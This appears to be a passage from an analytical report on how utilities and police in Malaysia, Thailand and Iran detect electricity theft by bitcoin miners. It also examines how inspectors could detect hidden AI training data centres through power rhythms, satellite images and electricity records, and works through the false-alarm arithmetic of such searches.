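Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia if operators pay their electricity bills and taxes, so the authorities mainly search for theft. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that 13,827 premises had used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025 (Eng, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*). This cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of 700 million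 ringgit a year.

Most of the farms are small. Police and other authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to figures given to parliament and reported in ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That averages 25 machines per raid, which would draw just under 90 kW at 3.5 kW each. A warm roof at a site of that size would be too small to pick out in a Landsat or ECOSTRESS pixel.

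A case in the state of Johor provides a check on these numbers. Police seized 71 machines from three houses and a shop on 22 and 23 July 2026, after about a month of mining. According to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026), TNB put its loss at 67,502 ringgit. At 3.5 kW each, the machines would have used about 179,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, which implies a price of 0.38 ringgit per kilowatt-hour. That is a plausible price for Malaysian electricity, so the estimated loss is consistent with the number of machines.

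At the same price, a national loss of 700 million ringgit a year corresponds to a constant load of about 210 MW. A single data center of that size would be easy to spot in daylight images. The same load split into 90 kW farms would occupy more than 2,000 buildings.

Malaysian authorities combine several methods to find bitcoin miners who steal electricity. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes drones that scan for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some searches start when a resident complains about strange noises. According to Eng, TNB also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, which helps it decide where to send inspectors.

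Police in Johor credited intelligence that they and TNB had gathered, but did not say whether it began with a tip or a meter reading. There are no published figures on how many Malaysian farms the drones found first.

Meters at the transformers would make the search more systematic. *TNB loses RM4.57b to illegal crypto mining premises* (New Straits Times, 2025) quotes the minister, Fadillah, on a pilot project to install them at distribution substations, alongside smart meters for customers. The project was still a pilot in November 2025, so TNB probably found most of the 13,827 premises in other ways. Nobody knows how many premises TNB missed, so the Malaysian record shows that the methods work but not how often.

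### Thailand: a large load that lasted more than a year

One of Thailand's biggest recent cases began with the utility's own measurements. Engineers at the Nakhon Pathom office of the Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA) noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses, according to Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026). On 21 July 2026, PEA and the Department of Special Investigation, a national police agency, raided seven places and seized about 1,900 mining machines from two warehouses in Samut Sakhon. PEA lost more than 280 million baht, or about $8 million, in stolen electricity.

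The warehouses had paid between 10,000 and 25,000 baht a month for electricity. PEA's governor said that running about 2,000 machines should cost around 22 million baht a month. That figure is consistent with the machines' power ratings. At 3.5 kW each, 2,000 machines use about 5 million kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost some 20 million baht at the tariff Thai Examiner gives, 4 baht per kilowatt-hour.

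The small bills alone would not have looked strange, although the newspaper credits them with exposing the fraud. At that tariff, 25,000 baht buys an average of less than 9 kW, which is reasonable for a warehouse with lights and a few machines. The bills became evidence only when PEA compared them with a measurement of the warehouses' actual use. That measurement had to come from the 22-kilovolt network, because the illegal connection was there, upstream of the customers' meters.

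The 1,900 machines would have drawn about 6.7 MW, more than the entire load on the feeder in the worked example. A monthly balance should have revealed a gap that large almost at once, but investigators believe the farm ran for more than a year. Thai Examiner does not explain the delay. PEA may not have balanced the feeder regularly, or somebody may have ignored the result. Investigators are examining whether public servants were involved.

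Electricity meters are of little use for detecting mining farms if the people who read them work for the miners. The Thaiger's *DSI uncovers 4 PEA officials linked to illegal crypto mining* reports that investigators accused three serving officials and one retired official of Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA) of supplying miners with electricity and transformers and watching the loads for them, in return for monthly payments of 100,000 to more than 400,000 baht. The authorities had seized 3,642 machines and estimated PEA's losses at more than 1 billion baht.

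Authorities found smaller Thai farms in other ways. Officials noticed unusual consumption and frequent power cuts before raids on 14 sites in the north-east on 21 June 2026, according to Coin-Turk's Turkish-language report *Taylandlı yetkililer, 5 kuzeydoğu eyaletinde düzenlenen baskınlarda 315 Bitcoin madencilik cihazına*. In Pathum Thani, police found 18 machines on the third floor of a building that looked abandoned. Thai Examiner's *Bitcoin mining soundproofed room found in Pathum Thani derelict building by police* (2026) reports that the monthly bill of 35.62 baht, about a dollar, stood out to investigators. But an abandoned building should have a tiny bill, and the police believe this one had gone unnoticed for more than two years.

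| Case in 2026 | Machines | Load at 3.5 kW each | First sign reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samut Sakhon, Thailand | About 1,900 | 6.7 MW | Unusual consumption noticed by utility engineers |
| North-east Thailand | 315 at 14 sites | 1.1 MW in total | Unusual consumption and frequent power cuts |
| Johor, Malaysia | 71 at four sites | 250 kW in total | Intelligence from police and the utility |
| Pathum Thani, Thailand | 18 | 63 kW | Unclear; the tiny bill stood out to investigators |

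### Can a meter detect AI training?

The meters in these cases show only how much electricity a building uses, but a much faster meter might also show what its computers are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether an inspector with one power meter could tell that a data center was training a large model when its operator claimed it was only answering users' requests.

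Training an AI system makes a data center's power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle, because the chips repeatedly pause to exchange results. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, each cycle takes about a second, and power draw drops by about 30% during the exchange. Power draw also fluctuates when an AI system answers requests, but no single cycle lasts because the mix of requests keeps changing.

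The method searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second because it assumes that a training cycle lasts about one second. That assumption comes from published measurements of data centers and chips, but Mughees and colleagues gave a cycle time of 25 to 50 milliseconds, which is 20 to 40 cycles per second and far outside the search range. Cycle times depend on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and the links between chips. Detecting a training run with a cycle much shorter than one second would require a different search and a faster meter.

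Even an honest operator's rhythm wanders, because every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or their network links clog. To follow it, the detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, using the Viterbi algorithm, a method that engineers also use to track submarines by sonar. The score of the best path is

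V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median in the same frame. The second sum subtracts a penalty, λ, each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency. A strong rhythm that drifts slowly therefore scores higher than a series of random peaks at scattered frequencies. The detector reports training if V exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated data centers without a main training run would pass.

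Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on 200 simulated traces of each kind, for several amounts of drift. It caught every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% when it was largest. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs without drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32% even when readings were more frequent, because the high and low halves of the cycle cancel out. A meter that filters out rapid changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. These requirements are modest for an industrial meter, but a household smart meter that reports every 15 minutes would not detect the cycle because it averages over about 900 of them.

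At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a data center with no main training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods. This stricter test produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. Deliberately disguising a run lowers the detection rate but is costly for the operator.

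All the power traces are simulated. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built their own model of how a data center's power varies when it answers requests, and they have not compared that model with real traces. They plan to test the detector on real hardware. There is better evidence for instruments much closer to the chips, though an inspector would rarely get that kind of access. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe around a chip's power cable, sampling 10 million times a second, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

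A detection would not quite prove training either. It would show that the load has a persistent rhythm, but other jobs may have one too, such as scientific calculations that repeat a loop or the processing of a large batch of requests. The researchers found that the power controller on a real Nvidia A100 chip produced its own rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, inside the range the detector searches. An inspector would have to learn which rhythms are normal at each site.

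The method also requires the inspector to know where the site is and to have a meter on its supply cable that the operator doesn't control. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this kind of monitoring as a way to keep known sites within the rules, and treat finding hidden sites as a separate problem. Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that they reviewed also use power monitoring to search for hidden sites, but they do so by looking for unexplained consumption, as utilities do. A fast meter at a substation might in principle detect the rhythm in the power use of a hidden training site on one of its feeders. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this, and the signal would have to stand out from the load of other customers' motors, pumps and air conditioners.

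## Iran: illegal mining and the blackouts

Tavanir, Iran's state power company, estimates that illegal mining draws about 2,000 MW, nearly ten times the load that Malaysia's losses imply. Tavanir's best-known evidence is a fall in national demand in June 2025, when the government cut the internet during the war with Israel. Officials have also given several counts of the mining machines, which don't agree well. These numbers matter because Iran has had repeated blackouts since 2021, and people disagree about who caused the blackouts.

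### Cheap power, licences and bans

Electricity in Iran is among the cheapest in the world because the state subsidises it heavily. The government legalised mining in 2019, hoping to earn foreign currency despite sanctions. *The Black-Market Drain* (2025), from the Israeli think tank JCFA, reports that a licensed miner pays a higher tariff tied to export prices and must sell the coins to the central bank. An unlicensed miner pays the household, farm or factory rate, or nothing, and keeps the coins. Miners who expected to avoid inspectors therefore had little reason to apply for a licence.

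In May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining until 22 September, according to Sykes (2021), *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*. The authorities closed the licensed mines for a second time that December to ease the winter strain on power plants, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran orders crypto-mining ban to prevent winter blackouts* (2021). Licensed mines now lose their supply every summer, from late May to late September, according to *برنامه برای شناسایی بیش از ۵۰۰ هزار ماینر غیرمجاز*, a July 2026 report by the Iranian news agency ILNA. The bans work only on miners the government knows about, so unlicensed ones keep running through the summer.

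To find the others, Tavanir pays for tips. The top reward was 200 million tomans (about $2,300) in July 2025, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). By January 2026 it had risen to 300 million, according to *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر* in the Tehran newspaper Kayhan. ILNA lists the July 2026 rates as 3 million tomans for each of the first ten machines, 2 million for each of the next ten, and 1.5 million for each one after that, so a tip about an 18-machine farm earns 46 million. The reward per machine is highest for small farms, which are the hardest to notice by other means.

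That same month Tavanir's managing director, Mohammad Allahdad, said that the power supply was better than in previous years and partly credited the campaign against miners. He also asked for a law making illegal mining a crime, according to ILNA's *برق مشترکان بدهکارِ استفادهکننده از برق غیرمجاز قطع میشود*. Power cuts were returning by the start of December. Parliament amended the law against mining without a permit at that time, according to the Russian business agency Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

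### Do the official figures add up?

Officials often report both the number of machines and the power they draw, so a reader can check one figure against the other. By February 2025 Tavanir had seized 240,000 machines drawing about 800 MW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). After the shutdown in June, Tavanir attributed a 2,400 MW fall in demand to more than 900,000 machines switching off. In November the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek quoted Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of the Tehran province distribution company, who put the national total at 427,000 machines, 95% of them illegal, drawing over 1,400 MW.

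Tavanir estimated that there were more than 500,000 illegal mining machines in July 2026. Kayhan's *«استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز» عامل ۳۰ درصد از ناترازی برق کشور* gives their load as more than 2,000 MW.

| Official figure | Machines | Power | Power per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized by February 2025 | 240,000 | 800 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Switched off in June 2025 | Over 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |
| Running in November 2025 | 427,000 | 1,400 MW | 3.3 kW |
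| Seized by July 2026 | 291,108 | 1,018 MW | 3.5 kW |
| Running in July 2026 | Over 500,000 | Over 2,000 MW | About 4 kW |

Most of these values per machine are reasonable. Hadi Sefidmou, who runs Tavanir's campaign against illegal mining, gives a range of 2 to 3.5 kW. But their agreement with his range is weak evidence, because officials seem to have calculated some of the totals by multiplying the number of machines by an assumed power per machine, without measuring the load. For example, 291,108 machines at 3.5 kW each would draw 1,018.9 MW, almost exactly the official figure.

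The counts are harder to reconcile. Between June and November 2025 the official number of machines fell by more than 470,000, yet Tavanir seized only about 22,000 in the ten months to January 2026. At 3.3 kW each, a 2,400 MW fall would mean about 730,000 machines, still far more than 427,000. ILNA also quotes Allahdad as saying that a 3.5 kW machine uses about 25 kilowatt-hours a day, worth about $8 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The correct figure is 84 kilowatt-hours, which would be worth about $8.

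Allahdad said in July 2025 that mining's nearly 2,000 MW was about 5% of the country's consumption and up to 20% of its shortfall. Peak demand was above 70,000 MW that month, and S&P Global's *Iran halts power exports to Iraq due to high domestic demand* (2025) reported 77,000 MW in August, so 2,000 MW was less than 3% of the peak. The 5% is correct only if total demand is 40,000 MW, which is a plausible average over a whole year. Mines run day and night in every season, so their share of the year's electricity is larger than their share of a summer peak.

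Mining's share of the shortfall is larger still. If demand exceeds supply by 10,000 MW, switching off 2,000 MW of mining closes a fifth of the gap but lowers demand by only 3%. By July 2026, Tavanir had raised its estimate of this share to between 20 and 30%, while its estimate of the mining load had barely changed. A smaller shortfall could explain the increase, since 2,000 MW is 30% of about 6,700 MW.

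Kayhan also reports that demand between 1 and 6 a.m. had grown by more than 10%, and attributes much of the growth to hidden miners. Mining would raise demand at those hours, but if night demand were 35,000 MW, a 10% rise would be 3,500 MW, well above Tavanir's estimate for all illegal mining. Other uses of electricity must have grown too, perhaps air conditioning on hot nights.

### The June 2025 shutdown as an experiment

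A mining machine without an internet connection receives no new work and cannot submit results, so it stops earning and normally uses very little power. If a government disconnects a whole country, the mining load should disappear within minutes, and the power company should see the drop in its records. Analysts had already used a January 2022 shutdown to gauge mining in Kazakhstan (Tully, 2022, *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery*).

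Allahdad's original statement about June 2025 was more cautious than most later versions. In a translation by Marin Consult, he says that load fell by "up to" 2,400 MW on the days without internet, and that Tavanir had worked this out "relatively accurately". He does not give the baseline demand he used for comparison. By November, CoinGeek was reporting that the government had shut down mines containing 900,000 machines.

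The missing baseline is a serious problem because 2,400 MW is only 3.4% of a 70,000 MW peak. Offices, shops and factories closed during the war, and many people left Tehran. A cooler day could also have lowered demand for air conditioning by a similar amount.

The 2,400 MW figure is also suspiciously close to an earlier estimate. Four months before the shutdown, when Tavanir had seized machines drawing 800 MW, it estimated that three times as many were still running, which would draw about 2,400 MW. The shutdown may have confirmed a good estimate, or officials may have found an uncertain fall in demand and settled on the number they expected.

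Hourly load data could separate the causes. Israel's attack began on 13 June and the near-total internet cut came on 18 June, which leaves several days of war with at least some internet to compare with the days without it. Demand from mines should fall in one step soon after the cut, and by the same amount at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Closed offices would lower demand mainly in working hours. An evacuation would lower it in Tehran and raise it where people went. If miners caused the fall, it should also have been largest on feeders with big unexplained losses, and most of the load should have returned when the internet was restored. Tavanir has these records but does not appear to have published them.

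The bitcoin network offers a second check. Its hashrate is the number of guesses that all its miners make per second, usually given in exahashes (EH/s), or billions of billions. Nobody measures this directly. As TheEnergyMag (2025) explains, analysts estimate it from how quickly miners find new blocks, the batches of transactions that earn them coins:

Hashrate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average time between blocks

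Mining difficulty stays fixed for 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so during that time the estimate changes only with how fast blocks arrive, which is partly luck. Miners find about 144 blocks on an average day, and chance alone typically makes that number vary by about 8% (one divided by the square root of 144). Commentators blamed Iran for falls of 5 to 12% in June 2025, but a fall of that size on a single day could be mostly chance.

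The network did lose computing power that month. It was heading for a cut in difficulty of nearly 8%, which is too large to be explained by chance alone over two weeks. TheEnergyMag attributes the loss mainly to American miners switching off when summer electricity demand was high. The steepest fall was at Foundry USA, a pool through which miners combine their work and share the proceeds. Foundry has to comply with American sanctions, so it is unlikely to have had many Iranian members.

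### The shutdowns of 2026

Internet traffic fell by nearly 90% between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. on 8 January 2026, at the start of Iran's next nationwide shutdown, and was close to zero by 10:15 p.m., according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*. It began to recover only after 18 days, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* (2026). There was no war at the time and little need for air conditioning, so a sudden drop in half-hourly load data that evening would be easier to attribute to mining. Mining would still not be the only possible cause. The government cut off the country because of large protests, and Filterwatch (2026) found that it had also disrupted domestic networks and telephones, so businesses that depend on them would have used less power too.

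The only figure for this shutdown comes from Gooya News' *قطع اینترنت دست مزارع غیرمجاز بیتکوین را رو کرد!* (2026), which cites unnamed government statistics. It reports that load fell by 1,300 MW when the internet went off, that the world's bitcoin hashrate fell by 10% at the same time, and that state-run mines were responsible for both drops.

They cannot both be due to Iran. The network's hashrate was about 1,066 EH/s that winter, so a tenth of it was 107 EH/s. To produce that with 1,300 MW, Iranian machines would have had to use only 12 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses). Philpot's April edition of *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, a quarterly estimate from Luxor, gives 14 to 17 joules per terahash for modern machines. Philpot (2026), in the same series, puts Iran's actual share of the hashrate below 1%. Other causes of a fall that winter included a Chinese crackdown in Xinjiang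 and a storm that forced large mines in Texas to switch off.

If the 1,300 MW drop in January is genuine, it casts doubt on the 2,400 MW drop of the previous June. Sefidmou says that illegal miners draw the same power in summer and winter. If so, a shutdown should remove about as much load in January as in June, or slightly more, since licensed mines may run in January. Either mining had shrunk by almost half in seven months, although Tavanir's estimates did not fall nearly that much, or at least 1,100 MW of the June drop had another cause.

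A third internet shutdown began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that it lasted 88 days. Philpot estimates that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to about 2, and attributes this to strikes on energy infrastructure and emergency power cuts. The timing gives that explanation some support, because the estimate for June was still about 2 EH/s even though the internet was coming back by late May. The lack of a connection was therefore probably not the main reason miners stayed off. Low bitcoin prices had also made older machines unprofitable around the world, though this matters less to a miner who steals electricity.

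A complete shutdown of ordinary networks does not stop every mine, because some can use satellite internet. ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز* reports that during the war inspectors found 110 machines and a Starlink terminal in a commercial unit in Tehran. Mining needs very little data, so one terminal can serve a whole farm. The fall in electricity load during a shutdown could therefore underestimate the amount of mining as well as overestimate it.

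### Iran's share of the world's bitcoin mining

Estimates of Iran's share of Bitcoin's computing power range from less than 1% to about 5%. CoinGeek cites a 2021 estimate of 4.5% from Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, but the network was much smaller then. In February 2026 an independent analyst, Shanaka Anslem Perera, suggested a share of 2 to 5%, with 700,000 machines drawing 2,000 MW. CryptoPotato's *U.S. Strikes on Iran Spark Debate Over Bitcoin Hashrate and Market Stability* quotes a miner who replied that the true share was below 5%. Philpot put Iran's computing power before the war at 9 EH/s, about 0.8% of the network.

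These shares can be compared with Tavanir's load figure. Most models that draw 3 to 3.5 kW need 17 to 50 joules per terahash. Even at 50, a load of 2,000 MW would produce 40 EH/s, or nearly 4% of the network. At 30 joules per terahash, it would produce 67 EH/s, or more than 6%. Philpot's 9 EH/s would need only 450 MW at 50 joules per terahash and 270 MW at 30.

Very old machines could explain the gap only if they used about 220 joules per terahash, more than twice as much as Bitmain's S9, which went on sale in 2016. An S9 draws only about 1.3 kW, so Tavanir's own figure of 3.5 kW per machine rules out this explanation for most of the load.

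Part of the gap may exist because the independent estimate is too low. Iranian miners have good reasons to hide their location from their government and from pools that observe sanctions, so estimates by country could easily place them elsewhere. Some may also mine other currencies. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, especially after the war. In July 2026 Tavanir still estimated more than 2,000 MW, while Philpot's estimate of 2 EH/s would need about 100 MW even with inefficient machines. For Tavanir's figure to be right, Philpot's would have to miss about 95% of Iranian mining. Tavanir may not have revised its figure after the strikes.

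### Mining, fuel or neglect?

If Tavanir's highest estimate is right, mining accounts for 30% of the shortfall and other causes account for the rest. The Iranian parliament's Energy Commission examined those other causes during the summer 2021 blackouts. In its report, *گزارش كميسيون انرژي به مجلس شوراي اسلامي درخصوص خاموشي هاي اخير* (2021), the commission put demand at 66,000 MW and the most that power plants could deliver at 56,000 MW. It blamed the lack of new generating capacity, rising consumption and poor policy. The 10,000 MW gap is five times Tavanir's current estimate of the power used by all illegal mining.

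Officials have not always named mining as the main cause of the blackouts. In 2021 the energy minister blamed them on mining, early heat and low output from hydroelectric dams, according to Middle East Forum's *Will Bitcoin Mining Bring Iran Down?*, an opinion article that also stresses the age of the grid. Drought lowers hydroelectric output in the same months that heat raises demand, so drought would cause a summer shortage even without miners.

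Winter shortages have more to do with fuel. Most Iranian power plants burn natural gas, which households also need for heating. In *Iran's energy crisis pushes economy to the breaking point*, Kendrick attributes weeks of severe blackouts to a gas shortage that forced the government to choose between supplying power plants and heating homes. Shutting down mining farms would save gas, but it would not fix shortages caused by broken power plants or low reservoirs.

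Criticism of the government's record comes from inside the country as well as from its opponents. Farhikhtegan (2025), an Iranian newspaper, wrote during the cuts of August 2025 that expert explanations differed but all traced the shortage to old policy failures. In *Iran’s Power Plant Crisis Exposes Years of Neglect*, written for an opposition outlet, Hakam (2026) blames the latest cuts on ageing plants, unpaid debts and failed investment. This explanation is close to the one parliament's own commission gave five years earlier.

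Some accuse the state itself of owning the biggest illegal mining operations. Gooya News says that the Revolutionary Guards and other state bodies run huge farms on public electricity, and Perera also linked much of the mining load to the Guards. Neither gives a measurement of a particular site. In July 2026, Allahdad asked for an investigation of possible conflicts of interest, but he did not say whose.

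Records of raids cannot show whether large illegal farms exist. The farms that Tavanir has closed are small on average, as one would expect if there were no large ones, but also if inspectors could not enter them. Load data from the high-voltage lines would be more useful, since a farm of 50 or 100 MW would be too big for an ordinary neighbourhood feeder.

### How inspectors found the farms

By July 2026 Tavanir had taken its 291,108 machines from 16,118 sites, an average of 18 machines and 63 kW per site. That is smaller than the average Malaysian raid. If the remaining farms are the same size, 500,000 machines would occupy about 28,000 more sites. ILNA gives Sefidmou's breakdown of how the discoveries came about:

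| Source of the discovery | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports from the public | 39% |
| Government bodies and other organisations | 25% |
| Inspections and monitoring in the field | 15% |
| Power industry staff | 13% |
| Other inspection methods and data mining | 8% |

Neighbours found more farms than any technical method. This is somewhat surprising, because Sefidmou also says that more than 90% of illegal miners take electricity unlawfully from the grid, which a utility with enough meters could detect by comparing the electricity entering each feeder with the amount its customers' meters record. But neighbours' reports and technical detection overlap, since a resident may report a voltage problem without suspecting a mine, and the utility's engineers then find one.

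That is roughly what happened near the southern city of Ahvaz in July 2025. Residents complained about low voltage, and the distribution company found 108 machines in an abandoned factory in the village of Khabineh. At 3.5 kW each, they would have drawn 378 kW, enough to overload a village transformer. According to Iran International, investigators also treat high electricity use and surveillance cameras at abandoned or empty buildings as warning signs. Allahdad said farms were especially hard to identify in large industrial areas, where a heavy load is normal.

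According to CoinGeek, authorities in Tehran found 80 farms with a total of 1,300 machines in the first six months of 2025, which is about 16 machines per farm. The site also reports that some miners use underground tunnels.

The places with the most seizures are not necessarily those with the most mining. Iran's anti-smuggling police ranked Kerman province first, with 21,169 machines seized, more than six times as many as in second-placed Khuzestan. Sefidmou's list of the provinces with the most illegal mining names Khuzestan, Tehran, East Azerbaijan and Razavi Khorasan, but does not include Kerman. A few large raids or a determined local police force could explain the difference, so a map of seizures would be a poor guide to where to search next.

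No published account of an Iranian raid appears to credit a satellite. Sefidmou's breakdown doesn't list satellites either, unless they are included in the 8% for other methods. By the earlier calculation for a modern, compact building, a 63 kW site would raise the average temperature of a Landsat pixel by about 0.01 °C.

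## How small a site can be found, and how many false alarms

An outside observer can probably find a 10 MW AI site, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide it. The usual signs weaken quickly below that size, and the mining farms typical of Iran are far smaller, at 63 kW. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and it is becoming less useful as newer chips do more computing per watt. Hidden sites are so rare that even a good test flags many more ordinary buildings than real targets.

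### From 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size of site at which each detection method stops working, which they call its "enforcement breaking point". They compare three sizes, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and no deliberate concealment.

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the most useful sign is the cooling equipment. A site that must remove 10 MW of heat is large enough to justify cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which rarely make economic sense below 5 to 10 MW. Such equipment looks out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. In an American survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Some very large AI sites, including Stargate in Abilene, use air-cooled chillers, so the absence of towers does not rule out a site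 of this size.

Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW, roughly the size of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that also stand on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten call a set of them on a small or mid-size building unremarkable, but their own figures suggest it is a little unusual. Central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space but only 3% of the buildings, so they are mostly on big ones. An analyst who looked closely at a small shed with 1 MW of chillers might well become suspicious, but 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, which is too many to study closely.

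A site with 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive exterior features. It fits in a shipping container, and its outdoor condensers look like those of ordinary commercial air conditioning. About 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of this kind.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. An investigator could compare every 10 MW load in a country with a list of known data centers, factories and mines, but a steady 100 kW load is hard to pick out among those of millions of ordinary businesses.

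Other instruments do not help much in finding smaller sites. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only an ordinary exterior, and the aircraft need access to the airspace. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be placed near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little about AI training, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

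### The evidence for 10 MW

The 10 MW figure is based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The largest site the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere between that and the capacity of the smallest site it found, not necessarily 10 MW.

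Koopmanschap and Barten write of their own conclusion that one open study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. Deliberate concealment, however, could raise the smallest detectable size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

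They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a countrywide search, that rate matters at least as much as the share of sites found.

### False alarms when hidden sites are rare

Suppose a country has a million buildings and 10 of them contain hidden AI sites. A test finds 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. It flags 9 of the 10 hidden sites, along with about 10,000 ordinary buildings. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct, although the test classifies 99% of buildings correctly.

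The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

Odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of hidden sites flagged ÷ share of other buildings flagged)

Here the odds that a building is a hidden site start at 1 to 99,999, and an alarm multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 1,100. If a second independent test of the same quality also flags the building, the odds are multiplied by 90 again. The table shows how many buildings remain if investigators keep only those flagged by every test.

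| Independent tests | Hidden sites still flagged | Ordinary buildings still flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 8 | About 100 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7 | About 1 | 88% |

Each extra test also misses a tenth of the remaining hidden sites. If investigators instead followed up every building that either of two tests flagged, they would find 9.9 of the 10 sites on average, but they would have to check about 20,000 ordinary buildings.

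Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on who has to check them. Iran's power company has closed more than 16,000 mining farms, so a government with inspectors in every province could work through such a list. An observer abroad could not, because they would have only more images to consult.

The rarity of the sites matters as much as the quality of the test. If the same million buildings contained 1,000 illegal mining farms, the test would flag 900 of them, and one alarm in twelve would be correct. This is partly why fairly crude methods can work against illegal mining but would work badly against a handful of AI sites.

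The table's second and third rows are too optimistic for most real searches, because a building that causes a false alarm in one test is often likely to cause one in the next. A cold store, with its large outdoor cooling equipment and steady load, could cause false alarms in daylight images, electricity records and thermal images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent, which is true for many buildings but not for cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories.

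Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from buildings of this sort, and that they set off the other test as often as a real site would. About 1,800 of them would remain after both tests, plus 80 of the other 8,000. Investigators would then have 8 hidden sites among nearly 1,900 alarms, instead of among the roughly 108 shown in the table. Repeating the same test does not help with such buildings either, because twenty thermal images of a cold store only measure its warmth more precisely.

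It would be more useful to check for something that distinguishes a data center from a cold store. Food lorries at the loading bay would rule out most cold stores as suspected data centers, and a record of AI chips delivered to the address would be much stronger evidence of a data center than another measurement showing a warm roof.

### Less power for the same computing

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today will need about 7 MW next year, 5 MW the year after, and 1 MW in a little under seven years, if the owner can get the new chips.

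Epoch AI estimates that each building at Google's Omaha site has 79 MW of IT power, but the buildings differ greatly in computing capacity.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1,980 W |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1,650 W |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 710 W |
| 4 (projected) | January 2028 | 304,000 | 260 W |
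| 5 (projected) | July 2028 | 401,000 | 200 W |

These are estimates, and Epoch AI has not inspected the chips. Where it lacks hardware details, it infers the chip type from what the company was probably installing at the time, so the trend in the table partly reflects that assumption. If the projection for 2028 is right, 10,000 H100-equivalents will need about 2 MW of IT power, or 2.4 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2. That is less than the 3.2 MW site that Clymer's classifier missed.

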